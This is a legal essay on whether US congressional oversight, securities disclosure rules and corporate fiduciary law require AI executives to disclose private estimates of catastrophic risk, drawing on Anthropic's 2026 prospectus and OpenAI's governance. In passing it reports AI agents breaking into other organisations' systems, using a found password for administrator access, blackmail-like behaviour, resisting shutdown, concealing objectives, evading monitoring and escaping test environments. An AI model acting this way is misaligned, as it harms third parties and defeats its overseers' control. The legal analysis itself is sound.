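On August 10, Casar, Ramirez and colleagues (2026), 19 members in all, also asked House Speaker Mike Johnson to arrange open hearings at which the heads of the largest AI companies would testify under oath. Stanciuc (2026) explained in *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* that members of the minority party can't call a hearing or issue a subpoena, and there was no sign that day that Johnson had agreed. Casar was still writing to Altman at the end of October.

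AI chief executives had testified before, but often about other subjects. Altman testified at a May 2025 hearing about competition with China (Brown, 2025, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman and other US tech leaders testify to Congress*). That November, a House committee asked Amodei to appear at a hearing on Chinese hackers' use of Claude (Axios, 2025, *Anthropic CEO called to testify on Chinese AI cyberattack*). Foreign legislatures have even less leverage. Altman and Amodei both declined to attend an Australian Senate inquiry in September 2026, though Anthropic asked for another date (Stan, 2026, *Altman and Amodei will skip Australia's Senate inquiry on AI*).

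On September 9, Josh Hawley, the Republican chairman of a Senate subcommittee on disaster management, told Altman that the subcommittee was investigating the Hugging Face break-in. Deccan Chronicle reported that he sent 16 questions, demanded records by October 1 and accused OpenAI of having "redacted many important details". A knowingly false reply to Hawley would be much more likely to violate section 1001 than the same reply to Casar, because Hawley wrote as chairman of an investigating subcommittee.

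Hawley mentioned warnings of existential risk, but his accusation was about what OpenAI knew and when. *Concerns About The Dangers Of AI Are Growing* (International Business Times, 2026) quotes him alleging that OpenAI knew by May that its agents were using unauthorized message boards, and that in early July its leaders approved restarting tests without understanding what the agents were doing. Emails and server records could prove or disprove both claims.

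Congress can get a chief executive to testify under oath when the party in control wants to. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, testified to a Senate committee on December 3, 2026, two days after House members had questioned him privately for more than 11 hours. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that he acknowledged smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia's chips into China. The senators were investigating export controls and national security, not catastrophic risk from AI.

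Democrats won both chambers in November and will gain subpoena power on January 3, 2027 (Hendrix and Jackson, 2026, *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda*). Defying a valid committee subpoena is a crime, although the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. Witnesses can refuse to answer questions that might incriminate them. A subpoena for documents could be more useful than a hearing, because it would cover what the example executive wrote about the risk before having any reason to prepare an answer for Congress.

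## What securities law makes companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must describe what could go wrong with its business, even if nobody asks. On October 26, 2026, Anthropic made such a disclosure, telling investors that advanced AI might threaten humanity's existence. These rules come closer than tort or fraud law to an affirmative duty to disclose catastrophic risk, but companies owe the duty only to investors.

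### Risk factors and materiality

Before offering shares, a company files a registration statement with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), usually on a form called the S-1. Most of it is the prospectus that buyers receive. Item 105 of the SEC's Regulation S-K requires a risk factors section that discusses the material factors that make the investment "speculative or risky" and explains how each one affects the company. The SEC discourages companies from listing risks that any business faces. Once its shares are trading, a company must also include risk factors in its annual reports.

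SEC staff review the draft and can ask for changes, but they don't vouch for the final version. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the usual notice that no regulator has "passed upon the accuracy or adequacy of this prospectus".

The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts weigh the probability of an uncertain event against its size. If the example executive's company is worth $1.5 trillion, a 15% chance of losing everything is an expected loss of $225 billion, and even a 0.1% chance is one of $1.5 billion.

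A company may have to disclose a danger even if it is unproven. In *Matrixx Initiatives v. Siracusano* (2011), the maker of a cold remedy argued that it didn't have to mention reports of users losing their sense of smell because there were too few to be statistically significant. The Supreme Court refused to make statistical significance the test.

So the risk of catastrophe could well be material. But Item 105 concerns the risk itself, and a company can describe it without giving a number or naming anyone who believes in it.

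### Who can sue over a false statement

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 lets buyers sue if a registration statement, when it took effect, contained a false material statement or left out a material fact that the rules required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. Buyers don't have to prove intent to deceive. The company has very few defenses, but the chief executive and directors can escape liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and believed the document on good grounds. The example executive could not use this defense for a statement they privately disbelieved.

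Rule 10b-5, the SEC's general rule against fraud, applies more broadly. It covers statements made in connection with buying or selling securities, which can include a television interview, and it applies to private companies as well as listed ones. But investors who sue under it must prove much the same things as in an ordinary fraud suit, including scienter. The SEC can also bring its own cases, some of which require proof only of negligence, like the one that cost Boeing's chief executive $1 million.

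The deadlines for suing are too short for a danger that may take many years to materialize. Investors have at most three years from the offering to sue under Section 11, and five years from the violation under Rule 10b-5. If the example executive's 15% risk were spread evenly over ten years, about two-thirds of it would fall after the three-year deadline. A lawsuit is therefore more likely to follow a leaked email than a catastrophe, with investors suing over the drop in share price that the email caused.

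### When an opinion is actionable

In *Virginia Bankshares v. Sandberg* (1991), a bank's directors had urged minority shareholders to accept $42 a share in a merger, calling the price "high" and "fair". A shareholder claimed that the directors didn't believe this. The Supreme Court held that such opinions can be false statements of material fact, because shareholders reasonably expect directors to mean what they say and to have a basis for it. But it also held that directors are liable only if the opinion is wrong about its subject as well as insincere. A director who called the price fair while doubting it would not be liable if the price really was fair.

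*Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015) applied similar reasoning to Section 11. Omnicare supplied drugs to nursing homes and had written in a registration statement that it believed its contracts were lawful. The federal government later accused it of taking kickbacks from drug manufacturers. The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact just because it turns out to be mistaken. An investor can still win in three ways:

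1. the speaker did not hold the opinion;
2. the opinion included a factual claim that was false;
3. the speaker left out facts about the basis for the opinion, and a reasonable investor would have been misled as a result.

Suppose the example executive signs a prospectus that says "We believe there is no realistic prospect of our models causing a catastrophe." An old email giving the 15% figure would be strong evidence for the first route, though the company might reply that "we" meant the board, most of whom did believe the statement. A larger problem is that the *Omnicare* Court kept the limit from *Virginia Bankshares*, under which an insincere opinion does not create liability if what it asserts is true. The Court's example was a chief executive who says her company's televisions have the highest resolution on the market and wrongly doubts it. A television's resolution can be measured,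 but investors suing over the AI prospectus would have to persuade a jury that there had been a realistic prospect of catastrophe. They could use test results and surveys of researchers, but they might still lose even though the executive had plainly lied about their own belief.

The second route is much easier if the company gives a reason. If the sentence continued "because none of our models has ever evaded monitoring", and the logs showed that several had, investors would not need to prove what the executive believed or how likely a catastrophe was.

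The third route depends on what investors would assume about how the company formed its opinion. The Court said that a company would mislead them if it called its conduct lawful without consulting a lawyer, or against its lawyers' advice, but that it didn't have to mention the doubts of a single junior attorney. Similarly, an AI company that called a release safe would mislead investors if it left out its head of safety's written advice to delay, but probably not if it left out a new engineer's worries. Investors who sue must also identify the particular facts that the company omitted, which the Court called "no small task".

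### Silence and forecasts

If an executive says nothing, investors have no stated opinion to challenge. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), investors sued a company whose subsidiary stored large quantities of high-sulfur fuel oil. They said SEC rules required the company to discuss a rule, adopted by a United Nations agency, that would sharply restrict the use of that fuel in shipping. The Supreme Court unanimously held that pure omissions are not actionable under Rule 10b-5(b), the part of the rule on misleading statements, but that half-truths are. The Court likened a pure omission to a child not telling his parents he ate a whole cake, and a half-truth to the child telling them he had dessert.

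Saying nothing about catastrophic risk is riskier in an initial public offering (IPO), because Section 11 covers omissions of required facts. If the risk is material, the company could be liable for leaving it out of the prospectus. After the listing, private investors could not sue under Rule 10b-5(b) over a similar omission from the annual report, though the SEC could still take action. In practice, few AI companies could claim to have been purely silent. A company that discusses biased answers and software failures at length as AI risks, but omits the danger its chief executive fears most, has arguably told a half-truth.

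In an interview, the example executive could safely say "no comment", which the Court wrote in *Basic* generally counts as silence. The company in that case had instead publicly denied merger talks that were under way.

Companies can also mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as only a possibility. Facebook warned in its risk factors that outsiders might misuse its users' data, when the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had already done so. In 2023 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue over this. The Supreme Court agreed to hear Facebook's appeal, then dismissed it in November 2024 without a ruling. An AI developer can reduce the risk of a similar suit by disclosing when an event it warns about has already happened.

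In 1995 Congress created a safe harbor for forecasts. It protects a listed company from private suits over a forward-looking statement if the company attaches meaningful warnings, or if investors can't prove that the speaker knew the statement was false. Some appeals courts protect even a forecast that the speaker disbelieved, as long as the warnings were good enough. The safe harbor excludes initial public offerings, so it did not cover Anthropic's prospectus. It can cover the company's later annual reports, but it is unclear whether a forecast about human survival would qualify, because the statute mostly describes forecasts about a company's finances and plans.

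The rules on IPOs can also discourage candor. Before filing publicly, a company may not promote its shares, and regulators can treat publicity that stirs up interest as an illegal offer. Anthropic (2026) announced its confidential draft registration statement on June 1 under a rule that permits only a bare notice, and gave neither a price nor a number of shares. A cautious lawyer might advise an executive against giving an interview about extinction, even though it would be an odd way to promote shares, particularly since some critics call such warnings a sales pitch.

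### Anthropic's prospectus

Before Anthropic filed for its IPO, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) called the possible end of civilization "a doozy of a risk factor" and tried to draft one. The risk factors in Anthropic's filing ran to 69,800 words, according to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026). Reading them at 250 words a minute would take more than four and a half hours.

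ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes the filing's most discussed sentence in full. In it, Anthropic wrote that "concerns have been raised both within our organization and by other researchers", regulators and others that advanced AI could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" if its makers did not use appropriate safeguards.

That sentence contains no probability and does not attribute the concern to anyone in particular. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) mentions Dario Amodei's estimate of 10% to 25% but does not attribute it to the filing. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, complained in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the company mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and that it plays down the danger to sound like a normal business.

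If the example executive had signed the same sentence while privately believing the risk was 15%, investors could call it a half-truth. "Concerns have been raised" suggests a few worried researchers, and most readers would not guess that the chief executive is one of them. The argument is much weaker against Anthropic, because Amodei had already published his range. Courts ask whether an omitted fact would have changed the total mix of information available to investors, and a figure that newspapers have printed many times would change it very little.

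Anthropic was more specific about its models:

- Four of them had broken into other organizations' systems during security tests. In one case, a model used a password it had found to gain administrator access, changed settings and viewed someone's personal information.
- Some had behaved in ways resembling blackmail and had tried to resist being shut down.
- Its most capable models could give meaningful help to people trying to make chemical or biological weapons.
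- As models get better at concealing their objectives, the company may become worse at measuring whether they are safe.

The company also wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", wording that avoids Facebook's mistake. An outsider could also check these disclosures, unlike a percentage.

The passage on insurance is one of the few that describe a catastrophe as a financial problem. According to Nolan, Anthropic wrote that the damage from a catastrophic AI incident could exceed the capacity of any single insurer and "potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate". The earlier calculation showed that a developer could not pay for a very large disaster, and here Anthropic tells investors that insurers might not be able to either.

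Anthropic warned that people may use its own statements about AI risk against it in court. This was more than standard legal caution, because Florida was already using OpenAI's statements against OpenAI in court. Lawyers therefore had reason to keep the prospectus vague about who was worried, but Section 11 gave them reason to mention the worry somewhere.

### What rivals have told investors

*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) compares Anthropic's prospectus with that of SpaceX, which owns xAI and went public in June 2026. Risk factors took up 93 of Anthropic's 335 pages, or 28%, and 38 of SpaceX's more than 250, or about 15% at most. Musk, who runs SpaceX, has publicly put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, so the gap in length doesn't reflect a difference in how worried the two chief executives say they are.

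The length of a risk section is a poor measure of a company's candor. Mills reports that Quantinuum, a quantum-computing company, used 50,400 words on risk factors in its IPO filing, though quantum computers are not considered an extinction risk. Meta used 15,600 when it went public as Facebook. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* cites Jay Ritter, a finance professor who studies IPOs, as saying that companies commonly disclose a wide range of risks.

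OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, as Stan reported, but it does not appear to have published a prospectus. It must publish one at least 15 days before it starts presenting the offering to investors. Sam Altman's lawyers will then face the same drafting problem, made harder because he has called the odds of extinction "very low" and declined to give a range.

In their annual reports for 2024, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta described AI mainly as a source of flawed or biased output, misuse, lawsuits, new regulation and damage to their reputations. They did not warn of human extinction. A respectable argument for leaving it out is that AI is only part of their business, and that extinction caused by any company's AI would hurt a supermarket chain's shareholders as much as Alphabet's. That makes it look like the kind of generic risk the SEC discourages companies from listing. The argument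 is weakest for Alphabet, which might create the danger itself because it owns Google DeepMind, whose chief executive, Demis Hassabis, signed the 2023 statement on extinction.

### How investors responded

Anthropic's warnings did not put off many buyers. The company priced its shares at $83 on November 18 (Ruwitch, 2026, *Anthropic IPO raises record $81.3 billion on strong AI demand*), and they began trading on Nasdaq (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*). It sold 980 million shares, which closed the first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price (DMNews, 2026, *Anthropic's prospectus warns of “existential risks to humanity”*).

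Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, with valuation near $1.5 trillion* (2026) calls Anthropic's IPO the largest ever by initial proceeds. SpaceX initially raised $75 billion, and $85.7 billion in total after its banks exercised their option to sell more shares. Anthropic set aside up to 20% of its shares for retail investors (ordinary members of the public), according to Revell's *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

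Buyers may have disbelieved the warning, or believed it and seen no reason to act on it. In Axios' *AI doomerism isn't on investors' list of worries* (2026), Mark Malek, chief investment officer at the brokerage Siebert, said he worried much less about AI ending humanity than about an operational or security failure. He pointed to CrowdStrike, a security company that lost a large part of its market value after releasing a faulty software update.

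His view makes sense for an investor. Someone who expects extinction can't protect themselves by selling Anthropic shares and buying bonds, because the bonds would be worthless too. The *Basic* formula gives an expected loss of $225 billion, but that figure doesn't help an investor choose between two investments that would both be wiped out. Smaller disasters are different, because a model that crippled a few banks could ruin its maker, and the surviving shareholders would bear the loss.

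A chief executive's fear of extinction may also matter to investors because it helps predict how the company will behave. On the day of the listing, according to DMNews, Amodei said Anthropic would train and release its models slowly enough to be confident of their safety. Someone estimating next year's revenue would want to know how much evidence of safety he would need. An executive who privately put the risk of extinction at 15% might cancel a profitable model that a less worried one would sell. This is the best argument that the belief itself is material, and it doesn't require proof that the belief is correct.

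### What investors' rules leave out

Chakravorti observes that the prospectus describes harms only as possible costs to Anthropic. For example, Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning that its models might improve faster than its safety measures, and that this "could adversely affect our business". Someone who owns no shares and lives near a power station that an AI system might attack has more at stake than an investor, but no rights under Section 11. Chakravorti wants the company to publish a separate statement about risks to the public.

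People who don't own shares benefit indirectly, since anyone can read a public filing and a chief executive has more to lose by signing one than by giving a speech. But the law also encourages companies to bury important information among minor warnings, because each extra warning gives them legal protection and they lose very little by making the document longer. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) cites an analysis in which 56% of the 500 largest US companies named AI as a risk factor in their latest annual reports, and an academic study that found such passages superficial. SEC staff who wrote to companies about their AI disclosures repeatedly had to ask for specifics.

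Strauss and colleagues also collected 7,856 reports mentioning AI that 1,741 companies filed on Form 8-K between November 2022 and September 2025. Companies use this form to announce important events between their regular reports. A language model classified the 7,440 reports that had enough text, rating 67% as positive and 18% as negative. This suggests that companies are keener to announce good news, but it doesn't show that they hid bad news. Many of the reports were about contracts and earnings, and news of a signed contract is usually positive.

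### Proposals to widen disclosure

Strauss and colleagues want the SEC to copy its 2023 cybersecurity rule for AI. Under that rule, a listed company must report a cyber incident within four business days of deciding it is material, and must describe each year how it manages such risks. They propose official guidance on which AI incidents are material, a new item on Form 8-K for reporting them, and a standing section in annual reports. That section would cover who is responsible for AI, how the company tests and monitors it, and which suppliers it depends on. They also want the SEC to keep prosecuting companies that lie about their AI.

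A separate item for AI incidents would fill a gap, because the cybersecurity rule is about threats to a company's own systems and data. If a listed developer's agents broke into another company, as OpenAI's did at Hugging Face, the victim would have a clearer duty to report it than the developer. Under the proposal, the developer would have to report the break-in if it meaningfully affected the developer's operations, customers, legal compliance or finances.

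That condition is also the proposal's main weakness as protection against catastrophe. Strauss and colleagues deliberately base it on business effects, such as a model mispricing loans or a service going down, and not on what a model can do. A model that escaped its test environment and was caught an hour later might cost the company nothing, so investors would not hear about it, although it could be the most important warning of the year. Strauss and colleagues acknowledge that corporate disclosure can't fully deal with AI's opacity or its unexpected behavior.

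Their last proposal concerns companies that stay private. The JOBS Act of 2012 raised the threshold at which a company must start reporting from 500 shareholders to 2,000, or 500 who are not wealthy or professional investors. Employees who were paid in stock don't count toward the threshold, and an investment vehicle with many backers can count as a single shareholder. Strauss and colleagues would count the backers individually and limit how much a company can raise privately before it has to report, perhaps to $1 billion. When they wrote, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI were all private. Anthropic has since listed and xAI belongs to a listed company, so these changes would now matter most for OpenAI, if it delays its own offering, and for later startups.

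Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, wants a tougher regulator. After the S-1 appeared, she wrote to Amodei that its risks "demand greater scrutiny before they become intertwined with the public capital markets", according to DMNews. The offering went ahead three weeks later.

None of these proposals would require the example executive to reveal the 15% figure, but SEC staff could use their existing powers to obtain similar information. When a company writes that "concerns have been raised" internally about human extinction, the staff could ask who raised them and whether the person signing the prospectus agrees.

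## What officers and directors owe the company and its public purpose

A company's own directors can ask who inside it fears extinction without waiting for a stock offering. Corporate law makes them partly responsible for learning about serious dangers, and makes the chief executive responsible for telling them. Anthropic, OpenAI and Alphabet are all Delaware corporations, so most of the relevant law comes from that state's courts. (SpaceX, which owns xAI, is incorporated in Texas.)

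Directors and officers owe the company a duty of care, which includes making decisions on adequate information, and a duty of loyalty, which means putting its interests ahead of their own. A shareholder who thinks they have breached these duties can sue on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, and any damages go to the company.

### How the Caremark duty developed

The Caremark duty requires directors to set up a system for reporting the company's central legal and safety risks, and to act on the reports. It is named after a health-care company that pleaded guilty to mail fraud after paying doctors who referred patients to it, and spent about $250 million on fines and repayments. Shareholders sued the directors for failing to notice. In 1996 William Allen, chief judge of Delaware's Court of Chancery, approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing. But he wrote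 that directors must try in good faith to make sure news of such problems reaches them in time. He also called this kind of claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win.

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted Allen's rule in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006). AmSouth, a bank, had paid $50 million in fines and penalties because employees failed to report suspicious transactions. The court held that directors breach their duty if they set up no reporting system at all, or if they set one up and then consciously ignore it. Both require bad faith, which the law firm Goodwin (2019) explains as being "conscious of the fact that they were not doing their jobs". AmSouth's directors won because the bank's reporting system was reasonable, even though it had failed. The court also classed a *Caremark* breach as disloyalty, which matters because a Delaware company's charter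 can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness but not for disloyalty.

Citigroup's shareholders sued its directors under the duty of oversight after the bank lost billions on subprime mortgages, arguing that the directors had ignored obvious warnings about the housing market. The Court of Chancery rejected the claim in 2009. It said that the duty concerns wrongdoing such as fraud and lawbreaking, and that judges should not hold directors liable for misjudging a business risk.

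For years, directors nearly always won. That began to change with *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), a Delaware Supreme Court case about contaminated ice cream that killed three people. Between 2009 and 2013, inspectors repeatedly found sanitation problems at Blue Bell Creameries' plants. In 2014 the company received ten positive tests for listeria, a dangerous bacterium. According to the shareholder's complaint, managers knew about the tests, but the board's minutes didn't mention listeria until after a recall in February 2015.

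The lower court had dismissed the suit because Blue Bell had sanitation manuals and outside auditors. The Supreme Court reinstated it because these were management's systems and the board had none of its own. The board had no food safety committee, no regular discussions of food safety and no rule about what managers had to report, so managers could choose whether to mention the subject. The court considered food safety "mission critical" for a company that sold only ice cream. The law firm Jones Day (2019) did not consider the ruling a major change, since the court asked only that a board "try".

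The suit nearly failed for another reason. Before suing on a company's behalf, a shareholder must usually ask the board to sue, or show that directors with at least half the votes could not judge the request fairly. The lower court found that directors with seven of Blue Bell's 15 votes were too close to the chief executive's family, one vote short of the eight required. The Supreme Court also counted W.J. Rankin, a former finance chief who owed his career to the family, which had led a campaign that raised over $450,000 to name a college building after him.

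Boeing's shareholders brought a similar suit after the two 737 MAX crashes, and in 2021 the Court of Chancery let their claims against the directors proceed. According to JD Supra, the court relied on allegations that the board had failed to set up its own reporting system for airplane safety and had turned "a blind eye to a red flag", the first crash. The complaint also alleged that directors had publicly boasted of safety oversight they never carried out. The judge took the boasts as evidence that the directors knew what they should have been doing.

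Two months later, the parties settled for $237.5 million, which the directors' insurers paid. The money went to Boeing because the suit sought to recover Boeing's losses, and the families of the 346 people who died got nothing from it. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation safety. The court had dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers, according to Potter Anderson's *In Re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*.

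In January 2023, the Delaware Court of Chancery held that officers, like directors, owe a duty of oversight, in what Covington (2023) describes as the first Delaware ruling of its kind. McDonald's shareholders had accused David Fairhurst, the company's former head of human resources, of ignoring widespread sexual harassment. Under the ruling, officers must gather information about their own area of the business, which for a chief executive is the whole company, and report serious warnings to their superiors or the board. The court dismissed the suit five weeks later, partly because the shareholders had not shown that the board was unfit to decide whether to sue, according to Simpson Thacher's *Delaware Chancery Court Dismisses McDonald’s Derivative Lawsuit On Demand Futility Grounds* (2023).

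### Applying Caremark to AI

A developer that sells little except AI models depends on their safety much as Blue Bell depended on clean ice cream. If its board never asked for safety reports and a model then killed people, *Marchand* would be a good precedent for its shareholders. OpenAI employees told executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models, and that warning could count as a red flag under the second branch of the duty. If the executives never told the board, they did what Blue Bell's managers did, and since the McDonald's ruling they could be sued themselves.

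The example executive's 15% estimate is harder to classify. A defense lawyer would cite the Citigroup case and argue that the chance of a lawfully trained model causing a catastrophe is a business risk, however enormous. The shareholder would reply that Boeing's planes were also lawful to sell. The shareholder would have an easier case over incidents in which models break into other companies' systems, because unauthorized access is generally illegal. Each new AI safety law would widen the duty by giving boards another legal requirement to monitor.

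But even a board that fully complied might do nothing about the danger. If the directors heard about the 15% from the executive, questioned the safety team for three hours and then voted to continue, they would probably have satisfied *Caremark*. The duty requires directors to pay attention but leaves the decision to them. Weinstein, Epstein and colleagues (2021) place *Boeing* in a series of cases that followed a "corporate trauma" over product safety. A near miss that caused the company no financial loss would give shareholders little to sue over.

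Caremark suits can still reveal information. A Delaware shareholder with a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, can inspect certain company records, and Blue Bell's shareholder did so before suing. In 2025 the state limited this right mostly to formal records such as minutes and board papers. An email in which the example executive mentioned the 15% estimate would therefore usually stay private, while a board paper containing it might not. A cautious lawyer might therefore want the estimate kept out of the board papers, but Blue Bell's directors got into legal trouble because their minutes recorded no discussion of food safety.

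### Candor to the board and shareholders

An executive who conceals a danger from the board may be liable even if the board's reporting system is excellent. In *City of Fort Myers v. Haley* (2020), the chief executive of Towers Watson, a consulting firm, negotiated a merger without telling his board about a proposal to pay him far more at the merged company. The Delaware Supreme Court let shareholders sue him. It held that a fact is material to a board if it is relevant and important enough to matter to directors in making their decision.

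An executive's belief that there is a 15% chance of catastrophe would easily meet that standard when directors are voting on whether to train a more powerful model. This is probably the closest corporate law comes to an affirmative duty to disclose a belief. The usual objection that a bare number is uninformative is weaker in a boardroom, because directors can ask how the executive reached it, call in the head of safety and demand the test results. The duty is less clear when the board has no decision to make. It also doesn't extend beyond the board, since directors who hear the estimate normally have to keep it confidential.

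The half-truth about passed safety tests would be worse in the boardroom than on television, because directors rely on the chief executive to tell them what they need to know. The flat denial would be even worse than the half-truth.

Directors also owe shareholders honesty. In *Malone v. Brincat* (1998), shareholders alleged that the directors of Mercury Finance, a lender, had overstated its earnings for years and that the company lost about $2 billion in value as a result. The Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who knowingly give shareholders false information breach their duty, even when they are not asking shareholders to vote. The ruling protects people who kept their shares and so cannot bring private suits under Rule 10b-5, which are open only to buyers and sellers.

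When directors ask shareholders to vote, they must disclose every material fact. At other times, under *Malone*, they may not lie to shareholders but need not volunteer information. If the example executive is also a director, as Amodei is, a denial in a letter to shareholders could breach this duty, but a letter that never mentioned catastrophe probably would not.

### What OpenAI's directors said about Altman

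On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board". The directors gave no examples. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave, and Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, gave examples in 2024. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned OpenAI's startup fund, and that he had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. The journalist Keach Hagey reported in 2025 that Altman had told directors that OpenAI and Microsoft's joint safety board had approved three new features of GPT-4, when it had approved only one. That October, Ilya Sutskever testified that he had written a 52-page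 memo for the independent directors accusing Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". He acknowledged that much of his evidence came from one colleague, Mira Murati.

Former directors gave more testimony in Elon Musk's suit against OpenAI, telling the court that Altman had misled them, and the jury ruled against Musk on May 18 (Fortune, 2026). The case concerned whether OpenAI had betrayed its charitable purpose, so the verdict didn't settle whether Altman had been candid with the board.

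OpenAI's own inquiry was more favorable to Altman. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed his dismissal and concluded that it resulted from a breakdown of trust, not from concerns about product safety, finances or the pace of development. It also found that his conduct did not require his removal. OpenAI published only a summary of the review, so its conclusion is hard to assess against Toner's account.

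These complaints are about approvals, ownership and a product launch, which directors could check by asking someone else or looking at a document. None is about Altman concealing how likely he thought a catastrophe was. A board also needs much less proof than a court, because it can dismiss a chief executive it no longer trusts without showing that he lied. OpenAI's directors used that power, but could not make the decision last once the staff sided with Altman, though explaining their reasons might have helped.

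### Public benefit corporations

The duties described so far are owed to the company and its shareholders. Anthropic and OpenAI's business arm are public benefit corporations, for-profit companies whose charters name a public purpose. According to the prospectus, Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the best interests of people the company materially affects, and the company's stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

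Directors of a public benefit corporation have much more freedom than those of an ordinary company to accept a lower profit, so its executives can warn the public at some cost to the business. This removes one excuse for silence available to the head of an ordinary company, who might argue that a frank warning would reduce sales and that they owe shareholders a profit. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), gives Twitter's sale to Musk as an example of that pressure. He says Twitter's directors could not have turned down such a high offer just because they distrusted Musk as an owner.

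The freedom to warn people does not create a duty to warn them, and the law does very little to make these companies keep their promises. It protects a balancing decision if the directors were informed, had no conflict of interest and did not choose something that no person of sound judgment would approve. Directors who have not heard the example executive's 15% estimate may lose this protection because they were not informed, which gives the executive a reason to tell the board. But a failure to balance does not normally count as disloyalty, so a successful plaintiff would be more likely to get a court order than damages.

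Only shareholders can sue to enforce § 365(a). The Delaware Code's *Suits to enforce the requirements of § 365(a) of this title* requires plaintiffs to own, together, at least 2% of the company or, if it is listed on a national exchange, $2 million of its shares if that is less. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% of Anthropic is worth $30 billion, but because its shares are listed, plaintiffs need only $2 million of them. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83, and at that price one person with 24,097 shares could sue, as could a thousand people with 25 each. OpenAI's shares are not listed, so at a valuation of $850 billion its plaintiffs would need $17 billion of them.

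Members of the public can't sue, even though directors are supposed to consider their interests. Under the statute's express terms, directors owe no duty to people merely because the company affects them. Without that limit, anyone in the world could sue Anthropic over a training run, and judges would have to decide how much risk humanity should bear. That is a fair reason to limit lawsuits, but the limit leaves the people with the most at stake relying on shareholders to enforce a promise made partly for the public's benefit.

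The Delaware Code's *Periodic statements and third-party certification* (2023) requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of those it affects. The statement must give the board's objectives, its standards for measuring progress, facts about the company's success and an overall assessment. The company does not have to make the statement public.

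Anthropic goes further by publishing a report every year. Daniela Amodei, its president, writes in Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) that "we owe the public an honest accounting of our work". The first of the report's five goals is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". If that is one of the board's objectives under the statute, the company must give shareholders facts about its progress. Evan Hubinger's statement that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence would seem to be such a fact. The 15% estimate would not be, though it might influence the board's assessment.

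### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic has acknowledged that its legal form permits directors to consider the public's interests but doesn't make them accountable to the public. The company created the Long-Term Benefit Trust to address this. The trustees have no financial stake in the company and hold a special class of shares that lets them elect and remove a majority of the board. If directors ignored a serious danger, the trustees could replace them without having to prove bad faith to a judge.

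Their independence has limits. Fortune described a "kill switch" that would let a supermajority of Anthropic's investors end the arrangement. Since the offering, a company owned by the seven co-founders has held 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, and Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust. This makes outside investors less likely to force out a cautious board, but it also makes the Trust a weak check on the founders if they are concealing something.

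The trustees also depend on the company for information. The Trust's original 2023 terms entitled it to notice of certain actions that could significantly change the business, but not of a chief executive's private fears. An executive who concealed the 15% estimate from the board would probably have concealed it from the trustees too. Even if the trustees found out, they would have no duty to tell the public.

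### OpenAI's commitments to two attorneys general

Because OpenAI began as a charity, state attorneys general can enforce its charitable purpose on the public's behalf. Its October 2025 restructuring could go ahead only if the attorneys general of Delaware and California did not oppose it. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control of the new public benefit corporation and received about 26% of its shares.

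In return for the two officials' consent, OpenAI accepted several conditions:

- The Foundation appoints the corporation's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' profits.
- A safety committee of the Foundation can require the company to reduce a risk, and can stop the release of a model.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of major changes to its governance.

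For safety decisions, the second condition is much stricter than the ordinary balancing duty. Under it, a director could not answer the example executive's 15% estimate by saying that a delay would hurt revenue. The estimate is also clearly material to a committee that can stop a release. But OpenAI promised the officials notice about governance, not about what executives believe, and nothing on this list requires it to tell the public what the committee hears.

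The conditions may not last. One critic told Fortune that he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the agreement should the structure make it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. An attorney general, however, can object without owning the $17 billion of stock that a shareholder would need.

### A Public Risk Statement

Bhaskar Chakravorti wants Anthropic to issue a separate "Public Risk Statement", based on the company's existing duty to consider the people it affects. He and Oxfam have compiled a register of 103 AI risks that records how severe each one is, who was harmed and whether a remedy exists. Its entries include the cases of a person in the Netherlands wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm and a Polish doctor whose skills declined from relying on an algorithm.

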